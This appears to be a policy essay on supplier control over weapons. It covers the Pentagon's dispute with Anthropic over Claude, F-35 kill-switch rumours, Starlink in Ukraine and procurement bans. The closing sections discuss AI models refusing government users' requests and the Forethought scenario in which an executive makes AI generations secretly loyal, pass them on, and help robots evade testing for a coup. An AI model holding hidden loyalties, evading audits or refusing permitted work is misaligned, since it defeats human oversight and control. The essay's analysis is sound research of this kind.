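An army can audit every version of a weapon's software and still depend on the company that will write the next one. Since 2025 this dependence has caused disputes over an American AI model and an American fighter jet, and Ukraine has depended on an American satellite network since 2022. People arguing about such cases often misuse the terms "kill switch" and "backdoor".

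### Four kinds of hold over a weapon

A supplier can keep access to a weapon through a hidden backdoor, or through a kill switch that it has disclosed and the buyer has accepted. The weapon may also continue to depend on the supplier for updates, spare parts or a satellite link. A contractual limit is only a promise by the buyer not to use the weapon in certain ways.

| Hold | What the supplier can do | How fast it works | How the owner can reduce it |
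|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access | Disable, change or command the weapon without the owner's knowledge | At once | Find the backdoor and close it |
| Disclosed kill switch | Disable the weapon on command | At once | Take over the keys, or buy something else |
| Dependence | Withhold updates, parts or services | From seconds for a satellite link to years for spare parts | Keep stocks and a second supplier |
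| Contractual limit | Sue, end the contract or refuse to renew it | Weeks to years | Negotiate before buying |

One company can have several of these holds, and they can overlap. If a drone depends on a satellite link that the supplier can cut off within a minute, the supplier has something close to a kill switch. A company can also train a language model to refuse certain tasks, which adds a technical barrier to what would otherwise be only a written limit. If the buyer knows about the refusals, they are not a backdoor, but they can still stop a machine from doing what a soldier asks.

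### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Although Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, is not itself a weapon, the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the military could set it up to identify a target, decide whether to attack it and launch the strike.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits already applied when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200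 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, objected to any company having "veto power" over the military.

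On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

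Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running a black box that belonged to a hostile party and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. He wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record were about Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the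 ban that the company did not object to that use.

Michael also made a more practical complaint, that during the negotiations Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. If that account is accurate, any army would have good reason to refuse, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

Anthropic replied that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, told the California court that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users type. A deployed model does not change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor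 cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

This evidence came from the company's own employee. But the Pentagon, which had good reason to challenge it and had the models on its own systems, offered nothing to contradict him. It had also begun an audit for tampering and did not claim to have found any.

Ramasamy's evidence concerns access after delivery. It doesn't rule out a hidden trigger that someone trained into the model beforehand, and the Pentagon's tests might well miss such a trigger. Michael's worry about black boxes was therefore reasonable, but it applied to every AI company. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

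### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth applied the supply-chain-risk label under two statutes that define the term differently. Both cover tampering at any stage from design to maintenance and require the secretary to find that milder measures are not reasonably available.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
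| To what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system's operation | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product's operation |
| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Where a company can challenge the label | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court set aside the label under section 3252. The Pentagon's main argument had been that Anthropic had backdoor access, but Lin found that the Pentagon had backed away from it and that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access". That left the Pentagon's claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She added that many other software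 suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security days before he called Anthropic a threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Hegseth had also forbidden defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and the government admitted that this order had no legal basis. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier.

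The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the other label in April, when it refused to suspend that label while it considered the case. The judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

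On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label 2 to 1, with Katsas and Rao in the majority. Katsas wrote that section 4713 covers anyone who manipulates a product so as to deny its function, even without a bad motive. He read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under that reading Anthropic qualified, because it admits training Claude to refuse some tasks. The court noted that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and that the quarrel over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

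On the kill switch, Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The Pentagon could avoid new versions only by keeping an old one, and Bot Mutiny quotes the ruling that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

Katsas is right that when software refuses a soldier's order, the good intentions behind the refusal don't help the soldier. The point about new versions is much stronger as evidence of dependence on the supplier than of possible sabotage. The Pentagon decides whether to install each version and can test it on the tasks it cares about, but AI improves so quickly that an army stuck with last year's model would be at a serious disadvantage against an enemy with this year's.

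One of the refusals was also weaker evidence than it sounds. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and found no sign of malice.

Neither court found a backdoor, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument that he acted because of the contract. Anthropic had promoted limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Hegseth acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. That timeline is persuasive about what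 began the dispute, but it doesn't explain why he went far beyond cancelling the contract.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the First Amendment question. She argued that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. She thought the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" gave "manipulate" a similar sense, so the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon dislikes poses a certain threat rather than just a possible one. The company that replaced Anthropic would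 then have to accept the secretary's demands or face the same label.

Henderson's reading better fits the purpose of a law about supply-chain attacks. It also avoids discouraging openness, because suppliers have less reason to be open about their restrictions if open restrictions can earn them the same label as sabotage. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", but Congress may have wanted the law to cover more people without wanting it to cover honest suppliers.

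On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The case was still open in mid-November, and for now only one of the two labels stands. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted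 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### The F-35's alleged kill switch

European governments have a similar worry about the F-35, a Lockheed Martin stealth fighter that about twenty countries fly or have ordered. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and buyers of American weapons wondered what else it might withhold. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German electronics company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the F-35 was "more than just a rumour". He offered no proof, and his company makes radars for the Eurofighter, which competes with the F-35.

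The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the jet has a kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said that the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also denied that anyone could block its jets from outside. The seller and governments that have already chosen the jet are hardly neutral. They also can't point to an independent check, because the United States decided years ago not to give its partners the source code.

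Still, nobody has produced evidence of a kill switch. Building one would be reckless because the US military flies the same aircraft with much the same software, so an enemy who discovered the switch might be able to ground American jets too.

The United States also doesn't need a kill switch to limit a buyer's use of the F-35. The jet recognises enemy radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, which specialists must update as enemies change their equipment. American-run laboratories prepare these libraries for most foreign buyers. The software for planning missions and tracking maintenance is American, and spare parts come from a shared international pool that the American programme office manages. Schranzhofer himself said it would be easier to keep the jets on the ground by withholding support for mission planning.

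The United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters, then stopped supplying parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran kept some flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling components and making its own, but the usable fleet shrank. The F-35 depends far more on software than the F-14 did, so it would probably lose its value faster after a similar cutoff.

Suppose a country has 60 jets and, after its supplier stops sending parts, loses 5% of its remaining usable jets each month. It would still have about 32 after a year (60 × 0.95¹²). A kill switch would leave it with none on the first day. The gradual loss would give the country time to negotiate or find parts elsewhere. It could still fight a short war, but it would be in much more trouble in a long one.

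Some buyers have more freedom than others. Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronics to its F-35s and does much of the maintenance itself. In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested that Europeans could "jailbreak" the jet's software as people do with phones. He didn't explain how, and buyers would still need engine parts. The United States used its control over the programme openly in 2019, when it expelled Turkey for buying a Russian air-defence system and withheld the jets Turkey had ordered.

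### Starlink in Ukraine

A satellite link can fail in the middle of an attack, whereas spare parts run out slowly. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, a satellite service run by SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. SpaceX decides where the service works.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea with explosive sea drones that used SpaceX's Starlink network. Elon Musk refused a request to provide coverage there, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk first said that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, because there had been no coverage off Crimea to switch off. Musk therefore declined to extend a service rather than cutting one off, though the drones were useless either way.

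In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. Its sources said Musk had ordered Starlink shut off over parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals stopped working, troops lost their drone video, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The sources are unnamed, but the account is detailed and more than one person supported it. If it is true, the head of a private company interrupted an army's attack without permission from either the Ukrainian or the American government.

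An accident can have the same effect as a supplier deliberately cutting off service. On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs its core network, and no evidence suggests that anyone caused it deliberately. The worldwide reach of the failure supports SpaceX's explanation, since someone who wanted to hurt Ukraine could have cut off Ukraine alone.

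SpaceX used the same control in Ukraine's favour when it cut off the Russian army's access to Starlink in February 2026. Some Russian troops had been using the service to guide drones. SpaceX worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit Starlink in the country to terminals on an approved list. Some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered their terminals also lost their connections.

Everyone knew that SpaceX ran the network, so none of this involved a backdoor, and inspecting the robots would not have helped. The useful precautions are a second link from another provider and robots that can finish a simple task or return safely without a connection. A contract can also specify who may order a shutdown and where. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for some of Ukraine's service under a contract, which made SpaceX answerable to a government customer, though SpaceX still controlled the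 satellites.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

A supplier may be the only outsider who learns that an army is misusing a weapon. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls on a huge scale. No court had ordered Microsoft to act, and a lawsuit would probably have taken years. But the effect was limited, because the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by then.

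Supporters of a veto also point out that "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it seems, because the government makes the first judgment about what is lawful and courts rarely review secret operations. The law may also be out of date, as Amodei argued about surveillance. Supporters add that the maker knows best where its product fails. No air force regards it as political interference when an aircraft manufacturer says that a wing will break above a certain speed. Anthropic's doubts about using Claude in autonomous weapons were partly about such technical limits, while its objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle.

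One argument against a supplier veto is that voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but not Musk or Amodei. A company also sees little of a battle and may misjudge what it does see. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the Trump administration, and he filed a brief supporting the administration's side. But commanders under any government would find it hard to plan an operation around a tool that its maker might withdraw.

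An off switch that the supplier can still use is also a target for attackers, like any other emergency override. A supplier that could switch off an army's robots to prevent a massacre could also switch them off during an invasion, perhaps on its own government's orders.

Most of these objections apply to a power to intervene during an operation, and are much weaker against limits that both sides accept before the sale. An army that has agreed not to use a model for domestic surveillance can plan around that limit, and an enemy can't hack a contract clause. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude under Anthropic's two limits for months without treating them as a security risk.

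A contractual limit is weak protection if the buyer is determined to break it. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model, so it might never have learned of a violation. The buyer can also switch to a supplier that accepts fewer limits, as Hegseth told Amodei the Pentagon could. One company's refusal then does more to avoid complicity than to change what the army does. Refusal would matter more if the company had no good competitor, but its power over the army would then also be greatest.

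A sensible arrangement would therefore give the supplier a say over future sales but no power to stop or change weapons it has already sold. The contract would list every prohibited use and every task the model will refuse, so that the army could test them before relying on it. An inspector or court with access to secret records would decide whether the army had broken the terms, because the supplier can't see enough and the army shouldn't judge itself. If the supplier wanted to leave, it would have to give long notice, and the army could keep running the last version it had installed. The Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove Claude, which gives a rough idea of how long a replacement takes, though a weapon with a built-in model would probably need longer.

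This works best for a rich state that buys from companies under its own laws. A small country with one foreign supplier has less protection, because the supplier's government can block updates and parts regardless of the contract. The country can stockpile parts and insist on running the software itself. Or it can follow the states that restrict foreign drones and buy at home, if anyone there can build what it needs.

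## Do procurement rules and bans on foreign suppliers reduce the risk?

The United States increasingly chooses to buy its drones from domestic suppliers, and Congress is considering the same policy for ground robots. Banning Chinese suppliers removes companies that a rival state could order to install a backdoor, but it does much less to prevent a hidden takeover by other routes. No published American rule specifically requires testing trained models for hidden triggers.

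### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its chief purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its commander did not mean to attack. It also directs designers to plan for "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain as a possible cause of failure.

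A weapon needs protection against tampering, repeated cyber tests, and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Operators need a clear way to switch off its functions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service.

Unarmed machines are exempt, including supply robots and robot dogs that carry only cameras, although an intruder could use one to ram people or spy on a barracks. Weapons that attack only targets a human has selected must meet the testing rules but can skip the senior review, as can some supervised defensive weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, criticised this waiver as a loophole. It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019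 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. This definition fits some backdoors badly. For example, a backdoor that makes a target-recognition system ignore enemy tanks with a particular marking doesn't cause unintended engagements.

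Before a weapon enters service, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. This is sensible, but the fast update channel it requires is also a dishonest supplier's best route into the fleet. Engineers must test later changes, but a new version needs another senior review only if its algorithms, targets or intended uses differ substantially. Routine retraining probably would not require that review.

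In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), goes further than the directive on suppliers. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This forbids a hidden kill switch but allows one that the government has approved. However, a supplier willing to plant a backdoor would also sign a clause denying it. The clause would not help anyone find the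 backdoor, though it would help the government punish the supplier if someone did.

### How a drone gets on the approved list

The Pentagon has kept the Blue UAS list of approved small drones since 2020. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, created the list, and the Defense Contract Management Agency later took it over.

A maker that wants its drone listed must first show where the important parts came from. A 2019 law bars the military from using drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras, ground stations or operating software, among other parts. Security testers then look for weaknesses in the drone and its software. In 2025 the Pentagon began accepting assessments from approved outside organisations, which should shorten the wait for listing.

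This is better protection than a ban alone, because testers examine the machine. But they examine one version of it, and the next update can change what they approved. The law's list of parts also leaves out batteries and motors. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company with a drone on the approved list, and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone for months. A battery is an unlikely place for a backdoor, but China could still disrupt a supplier that the Pentagon had approved.

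### The Covered List and the robot bills

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost any new device with a radio before a company can sell it in the United States. It refuses to authorise new models of equipment on its Covered List, which is meant for products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list, including those from allied countries. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can keep selling models the FCC authorised earlier. In January 2026 the FCC exempted, for about a year, drones on the Pentagon's approved list and those with enough domestic content.

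In December 2024, Congress passed a law giving security agencies a year to examine drones from DJI and another Chinese maker, Autel, before the FCC had to list them. DJI asked for the examination, but no agency published one. A published audit would have helped everyone who still flies these drones, including both armies in Ukraine.

Three proposals would extend the restrictions to ground robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026) reports that two senators and a representative introduced the bipartisan American Security Robotics Act in March 2026. The House version went to committee in April, according to ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026). The GUARD Act followed in June and would use the Covered List, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). Chen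 reports that the House also put a ban on humanoid robots into its annual defence bill. A later text of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, no longer lists the ban among its procurement sections, so negotiators may have dropped or moved it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
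|---|---|---|
| American Security Robotics Act | Stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern" | No sign of progress beyond committee |
| GUARD Act | Have security agencies review humanoids and robot dogs from adversary countries, and block those that pose a threat | House subcommittee hearing in July |
| Section 163 of the House defence bill | Stop the Pentagon from buying or using humanoids from foreign adversaries | Passed by the House, but not among the procurement sections of the later text |

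John Moolenaar, who sponsored the GUARD Act, said that Chinese robots "contain backdoors that can be hijacked for espionage". Public evidence supports this claim for one model, the Unitree Go1. American robot makers would gain from a ban. The chief executive of Agility Robotics, an American robot maker, called the GUARD Act "an important market signal" in an endorsement that the Select Committee on China published. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, suspects that the American Security Robotics Act is partly meant to protect American industries that have fallen behind. A commercial motive doesn't reduce the security risk, but it gives supporters a reason to prefer a ban to a security test that a Chinese robot might pass.

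### Limits in other countries

China has treated American machines much the same way. In 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. In 2024 a Chinese industry body found that Shanghai-built Teslas met its data-security requirements, and some places lifted their restrictions. In 2025, according to Israeli media, Israel's army began taking back about 700 Chinese-made cars from its officers because it feared that their cameras and internet connections could leak information.

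Lithuania has a narrower rule for power equipment. Since May 2025 it has barred Chinese companies from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations, but owners can keep Chinese hardware if someone else manages the connection. A similar rule for robots would close a tunnel like the Go1's at much lower cost than replacing every machine, but it would not stop a trigger already in the robot.

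### What a ban removes

The best argument for a ban is that inspectors can't reliably find a well-hidden backdoor in a chip or a large model, so an army has good reason to avoid suppliers with a strong motive to plant one. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and a company that received such an order could hardly refuse or warn its foreign customers. A ban also prevents the supplier from sending software updates to the robots while they are in service.

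Most of the worst documented cases did not involve a supplier from an enemy country. Crypto AG was Swiss, and SolarWinds is in Texas. The xz Utils backdoor was in free software that domestic manufacturers also use. The Vision 60, whose control link had no encryption, is an American robot.

Bans on foreign robots can also miss foreign parts. One amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would have barred ground robots "manufactured or assembled" by certain foreign companies. An American firm that assembled a robot from Chinese parts could apparently still have sold it. Another House proposal listed laser sensors from some Chinese firms as well as whole robots, which would close part of the gap.

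Supporters of buying from domestic firms can reply that a government has more power over companies in its own country. It can inspect their offices, require security clearances for their staff and prosecute anyone who plants a backdoor. These are real advantages. An American engineer who sabotages a drone risks prison, unlike a Chinese engineer who does it on government orders.

The government still has to use those powers. In 2025 an Army official wrote that the Army could not verify the software in its new command system, even though American companies had built it. Clearance checks can reveal debts or suspicious foreign contacts, but probably not a chief executive's private plans, and anonymous contributors to open-source projects never undergo them.

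Invented numbers can illustrate how much a ban might achieve by itself. Suppose a Chinese robot has a 10% chance of containing a deliberate backdoor, a domestic robot has a 1% chance, and each also has an independent 30% chance of a serious vulnerability.

| Policy | Chance of at least one way in |
|---|---|
| No ban and no extra testing | 37% |
| Ban only | 31% |
| Testing that halves the chance of a vulnerability | 24% |
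| Both | 16% |

In this example, testing reduces the risk more than the ban does, and using both reduces it most. But the calculation counts every vulnerability as equally harmful. A hostile state could save a backdoor for the first day of a war and use it on the whole fleet, whereas someone might find and fix an accidental flaw long before then. If so, the ban is more valuable than the table shows.

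### Rules that apply to every supplier

An army can also require every supplier, wherever it is based, to provide a component inventory, give access to its source code and allow independent testing. The next table gives estimates of how each of these rules, and a ban on Chinese suppliers, would have worked in four known cases and one hypothetical case.

| Case | Ban on Chinese suppliers | Component inventory | Source code and a matching build | Independent testing |
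|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 tunnel | Keeps the robot out | Helps if the supplier lists the tunnel | Reveals the tunnel software | Probably finds it |
| SolarWinds update | No effect | Identifies affected customers later | Exposes the altered program | Probably misses it |
| xz Utils | No effect | Identifies affected machines later | Finds it only if reviewers also check the release package | Could find it through the slow logins |
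| Vision 60 control link | No effect | No effect | Probably finds it | Probably finds it |
| Domestic recogniser trained to ignore a marking | No effect | No effect | No effect without the weights and training data | Probably misses it |

Requiring source code access and a matching build works best overall, but suppliers resist this rule most. An inventory is much easier to get, but it mainly speeds up the response once somebody finds a problem. For the 2027 defence bill, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This could also speed up the response, because a unit that noticed odd behaviour in its drones could warn others that use the same model.

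Some rules that standardise software could increase the risk. The House defence bill included standards for a common operating system for small drones, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. One system would simplify training and repairs, but a single backdoor in it could expose drones from every manufacturer. The December text lists an "interoperability framework" instead. If that covers only how drones exchange messages, manufacturers could keep their other software separate.

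### The cost of checking and the pressure to buy

Bans can be expensive when domestic products are scarce. In 2021 the Financial Times reported on an internal memo from the US Interior Department, which uses drones to fight wildfires. According to the memo, the first drones on the Pentagon's approved list cost 8 to 14 times as much as the alternatives and were less capable. American makers have had years to improve since then, so the gap may be much smaller today.

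Testing can be fairly cheap for a drone that the military buys in large numbers. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones from 12 makers at about $5,000 each, and later 150,000 from five makers at about $2,300 each. If a thorough audit of one model cost $1 million and each maker supplied an equal share, the audit would add $400 to each drone in the first round, or 8% of the price, and $33 in the later one, or 1.4%.

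The delay that audits cause is harder to reduce. If an audit takes six weeks and engineers retrain the recogniser every two weeks, three newer versions will exist by the time the auditors approve one. An army at war might reasonably accept some risk of a hidden trigger to get a recogniser that can spot the enemy's latest camouflage, though an army at peace has less reason to.

The United States is hurrying to adopt new military technology anyway. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and within two months a memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In its *Explanatory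 Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also complains of the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology, and recommends about $92 billion above the president's discretionary request for drones and other priorities. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent testing office.

### No required test for hidden triggers

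Directive 3000.09 comes close to requiring a search for hidden behaviour in trained models. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and verify that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". Designers must make AI resilient to adversarial attacks and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. An ambitious tester could use these provisions to demand a model's weights and training data. But the directive does not mention triggers or specify how to look for them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

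The 2026 defence act also bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI systems from certain suppliers, including the Chinese firm DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI suppliers that covers data poisoning and tampering, but it does not prescribe a test of the finished model.

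Trump's June memorandum may eventually fill the gap. It gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Those methods could include a search for triggers, but the agencies may classify the methods, and then foreign buyers and most outside researchers could not judge whether they work.

The Pentagon could start with its approved-drone list, since assessors already examine each drone model before it is listed. It could require makers to hand over the recogniser's weights, training data and training code, and to submit each retrained version before release.

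## Could a developer use backdoored robots to seize power?

A developer could not take over a state with the robots that armies have today, because people still steer most of them and few of the ground robots fight. The argument that it could happen later comes mainly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assume much better AI than existed at the time. Their scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.

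### Six premises

Coups have always needed soldiers willing to go along with them. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Soldiers elsewhere can also stop a coup by refusing to take part. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

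Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove this obstacle, because a robot refuses an order only if somebody built it to. The next premise is that a developer could give the AI in such robots a secret loyalty.

Forethought explains how one person might do this. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with AI systems that openly obey the executive, then order those systems to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually an army or its contractors would use a later generation to design or run weapons, and nobody except the executive would have to know about its secret loyalty.

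The army would test the robots, but the tests might miss the loyalty. The company might have much better AI than its auditors, or it might refuse them access to the model's internals and training data. Even strict tests at the time of purchase could come too late, because the AI systems that designed the robots might already be loyal to the executive and could help the robots pass.

Finally, a coup may need only part of the armed forces. Forethought cites 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, 60 who did the same in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. The other units have to stay out of it, whether because they fear bloodshed, are confused or believe the coup has already succeeded. These cases are weak evidence about a large democracy. All three countries were poor and had been independent for less than 25 years, and French troops put Gabon's president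 back in office within days.

The conclusion depends on every premise. Suppose someone accepts the claim about soldiers and gives each of the other five a 50% chance. If the five were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 3% (0.5⁵). They aren't, because automating AI development would make it easier to insert a loyalty, pass it on and hide it from testers. Suppose automation has a 50% chance of happening, and each of those three premises has an 80% chance of being true if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three rises from 12.5% to 26% (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³), and the chance of all five rises to 6.5%. These numbers are invented, and somebody would still have to attempt the coup. But if one development could make several premises true, treating them as independent understates the chance that they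 all hold.

### Other ways to take over an army

Forethought describes three other ways to stage a coup with military AI.

| Route | Who would gain control | What is wrong with the army's robots | Could an inspector see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Someone outside the chain of command, most likely a leader of the AI company | Their AI serves a hidden principal | Perhaps not, even with full access |
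| Openly flawed chain of command | The head of state or a senior officer | They obey one person even when the order is illegal | Yes, by reading the specification |
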